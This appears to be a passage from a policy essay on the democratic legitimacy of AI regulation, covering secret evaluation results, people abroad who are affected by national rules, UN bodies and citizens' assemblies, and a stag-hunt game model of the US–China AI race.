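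Audrey Tang told a Japanese television programme in September that every check on AI must be "thoroughly open and transparent", according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). Without that openness, people can't check a regulator's reasons. Suppose a regulator withdraws a model the nurse's hospital uses, and tells her only that she would agree if she could see the evidence. She might well agree, but a regulator with bad reasons could tell her the same thing, and she couldn't tell the difference. She has to accept that the officials judge the evidence at least as well as she would, and the acceptability test doesn't let them take that for granted.

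Secrecy does less harm if it covers only the details of the attack. Suppose the regulator announces that the model succeeded seven times, that the limit, N, is 3, and that the simulated network resembled a hospital's. The nurse can then argue about the limit without knowing how the model got in. She still can't check that the model succeeded seven times. Normally she would rely on a rival laboratory to repeat the test, but now only laboratories with permission can do so. If the regulator gives that permission, it decides who can check its own result.

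Under America's Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge reviews secret evidence in private and may let the prosecution give the jury a summary instead, provided the defendant can still defend himself about as well. If no summary would be fair and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charge. An AI law could similarly make a company keep its model off the market if it won't show a regulator its test results, and make the regulator lift a ban if it won't show a judge its evidence.

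Lay people can also hear secret information directly. Erol Incedal, a London law student, stood trial in 2014 and again in 2015 on a charge of preparing for terrorism. The jurors heard much of the evidence behind closed doors, and the judge forbade them to reveal it. The second jury acquitted him of that charge, and the public has still not heard the closed evidence.

That is encouraging for supporters of sortition, but a jury has only 12 members. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 11 per cent for a jury and 63 per cent for an assembly of 100. An assembly could choose 12 of its members by a second lottery to read the secret file and tell the others whether the summary of it is fair. The security services would probably want to vet those 12, and rejecting any of them would make the draw less random.

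Legislatures usually leave secrets to a small committee. Members of the US congressional intelligence committees see classified material because voters elected them and their leaders appointed them, while their staff need security clearance. But a member who learns something alarming can't tell the voters. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government was secretly interpreting its surveillance powers. He couldn't explain what he meant until Edward Snowden leaked the documents in 2013. A committee that oversaw an AI agency would need the power to suspend the agency's decisions, because it might not be able to persuade the public without breaking the law.

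### People on the other side of the border

Another nurse, in Nairobi, has no representative on that committee, even though the agency's decision could affect her hospital too. If the American agency sets N at 8, a criminal anywhere could use an approved model to attack the hospital. If it sets N at 0, the hospital might lose a tool that could find weak points in its network. Kenya can ban a model at home, but it can't stop someone in a third country from using it.

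Foreign companies take the EU's powers seriously because its market is large. Few other places have much influence. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That leaves about 5 per cent for everyone else. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the campaign group Eumans objects that a handful of companies and two governments set nearly all the terms.

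Estlund's test may not help the nurse in Nairobi. The American rule binds the developer, not her, and no American official will fine or arrest her. Political philosophers disagree about whether everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, or only the people it binds. The wider principle would include her, but it would also give foreigners a say in American interest rates and wheat subsidies. The narrower principle would allow her to complain that the agency had exposed her to danger, but not to demand a vote. Her complaint is still serious, and the usual reply, that people can vote the government out, doesn't apply to her.

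The obvious remedy is a global institution, which would need some claim to legitimacy of its own. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for such institutions in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They call an institution legitimate if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people it addresses have moral reasons to comply that don't depend on what each rule requires. (This combines much of what Estlund separates into legitimacy and authority.) They don't think the consent of states is enough, because many governments don't represent their people, and they consider worldwide democracy out of reach for now. Their own standard asks whether an institution:

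- has the continuing consent of democratic states;
- avoids persistent violations of the least controversial human rights;
- provides benefits that would otherwise be missing, with no practical alternative that would do much better;
- acts broadly in line with its own stated procedures and goals;
- is open enough for outsiders to check these things and to challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

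A world AI regulator could meet this standard without holding elections. Secret test results would make that harder, because outsiders need reliable information to judge the regulator's performance. China's consent would not help satisfy the first condition, because China isn't a democracy, but a regulator that couldn't inspect Chinese laboratories would be much less useful.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that AI governance needs at least a minimum of democratic decision-making to be legitimate. They object that people often judge it only by its results. What democracy requires here depends on the kind of authority a body has and the kind of decision it makes. They conclude that much existing global AI governance lacks properties that legitimacy requires, and that handing certain decisions to AI systems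 would worsen the problem.

These two views could lead to different verdicts on a council of experts appointed by democratic governments to set N for the world. Buchanan and Keohane could accept the council if it worked well and published its reasoning. Under Erman and Furendal's approach, one would ask what part the nurse in Nairobi had in deciding how much danger to accept, which is the better question about risk tolerance. But if she has to wait for global democracy, the US and Chinese governments and a few companies will keep deciding for her. On either view, they have a weaker claim to do so than such a council would.

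### What the UN bodies may decide

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI but no AI regulator. All 193 member states established the panel by resolution, and its 40 researchers come from different regions and disciplines (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The panel published its first assessment on July 1. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limits the panel's work to non-military uses of AI. The panel can therefore report how often models break into networks, but it can't tell any government what rate to allow.

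Governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay, who helped lead its session on safety, describes the Dialogue as the place where the panel's evidence becomes direction for policymakers. Policymakers can ignore that direction because the Dialogue has no power to make rules.

Finlay compares this work with that of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which governments created by treaty in 1944 and which she credits with helping to make flying much safer. The comparison is useful, but ICAO leaves enforcement to national authorities, and a country can depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO. Governments have also not signed an equivalent treaty for AI.

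The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to this system. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Connected by Data hosts its interim secretariat. In July it sent out recommendations for the next Global Dialogue, and in September it ran workshops on how communities can hold their own assemblies. The campaign can't make decisions for the UN, and the assemblies it supports can't either unless governments give them a formal role.

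The Global Citizens' Assembly began in September 2024 with the backing of Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, and its first subject was climate. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, planned for it to start discussing AI in early 2026, more than a year after the launch. They argue that power over AI lies at the global level and that national regulation doesn't fit the technology. This goes too far, because nearly all the leading companies have offices, staff and customers in countries that could regulate them. Those countries' governments are often unwilling to do so because they fear losing the AI race.

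### The race as a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in September, Landemore and Tang try to answer the fear that China will win if America slows down. They describe a race between companies inside a race between America and China. American companies and officials use that fear as their main argument against binding rules, so ending the race between the countries would remove the companies' best excuse.

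They compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare himself. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead a country can gain by carrying on alone.

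The invented scores below show how this works. In each cell, the American score comes first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If America is sure that China will slow down, it does better by slowing down too, because 4 beats 3. If it is sure that China will race, it should race, because 2 beats 0. Now let q be the probability that China slows down. America can expect 4q from slowing down and 3q + 2(1 − q) from racing, so it should slow down when

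4q > 2 + q, which means q > 2/3.

If each country thinks there is an even chance that the other will slow down, both will race, although both would prefer a shared slowdown. If evidence raised each side's confidence to 75 per cent, both would slow down. Landemore and Tang conclude that the countries need assurance more than coercion, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang think a citizens' assembly could, if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments.

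The argument depends heavily on one number in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang say it isn't. A truthful witness couldn't solve that dilemma only by reporting that China had slowed down, since America would then have even more to gain from racing. Inspections might still help by reducing the gain from racing in secret. If China would notice within weeks and start racing again, America's lead might be worth only 3, which would make the race a stag hunt again.

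Some evidence suggests that the governments don't see a stag hunt. Trump dismissed September's warnings about AI as exaggerated, according to Eunews. He later said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). If Trump means this, he would score the shared slowdown much lower than 4, and no assurance about China would persuade him to join one.

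The Chinese government's preferences are harder to judge. Its foreign ministry complained about fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had called for coordination with China where possible, but also for America to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials might want a slowdown but reject one that left America with five times China's computing capacity.

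### Why Washington or Beijing would listen

Even if both governments were in a stag hunt, where each would cooperate if it were sure the other would, it isn't clear what the assembly would witness. Its members couldn't find a secret training run by themselves. They could confirm that inspectors got the access they were promised and that nobody had suppressed a report. That would help, but most of the assurance would come from the inspectors.

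Under the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, America and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites without a neutral third party. Mutual inspection may be harder with AI, because no American company would want Chinese officials near its most valuable model. There is therefore a good case for neutral inspectors, whom a technical agency with staff from many countries could provide.

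The assembly's independence would also be in doubt. If organisers drew 100 members in proportion to the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese and 4 American, as Washington would surely point out. Washington could also ask whether the Chinese members were free to report that their own government had cheated, and Beijing might be just as suspicious of members from America's allies.

Landemore's penalties for staying out of a global process, such as losing chip supplies, are a weak threat to the United States, which has three quarters of the world's computing capacity, and to China, which already faces chip restrictions. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but neither seems likely to use it against the United States on behalf of a citizens' assembly.

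Public opinion may be a better reason for Washington to listen. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Those voters could use an assembly's findings against a politician who claimed nobody else was willing to slow down. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to punish their government.

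An assembly could be more useful before any inspections begin. Two countries that agree to slow down have to define what counts as slowing down, and neither will want to adopt the other's definition. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. An assembly could propose a limit on risk that neither government wrote, so both could accept it without seeming to give way. Both governments would first have to want a slowdown. The United States and China both wanted to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 they agreed, without an assembly, not to delegate those decisions to AI.
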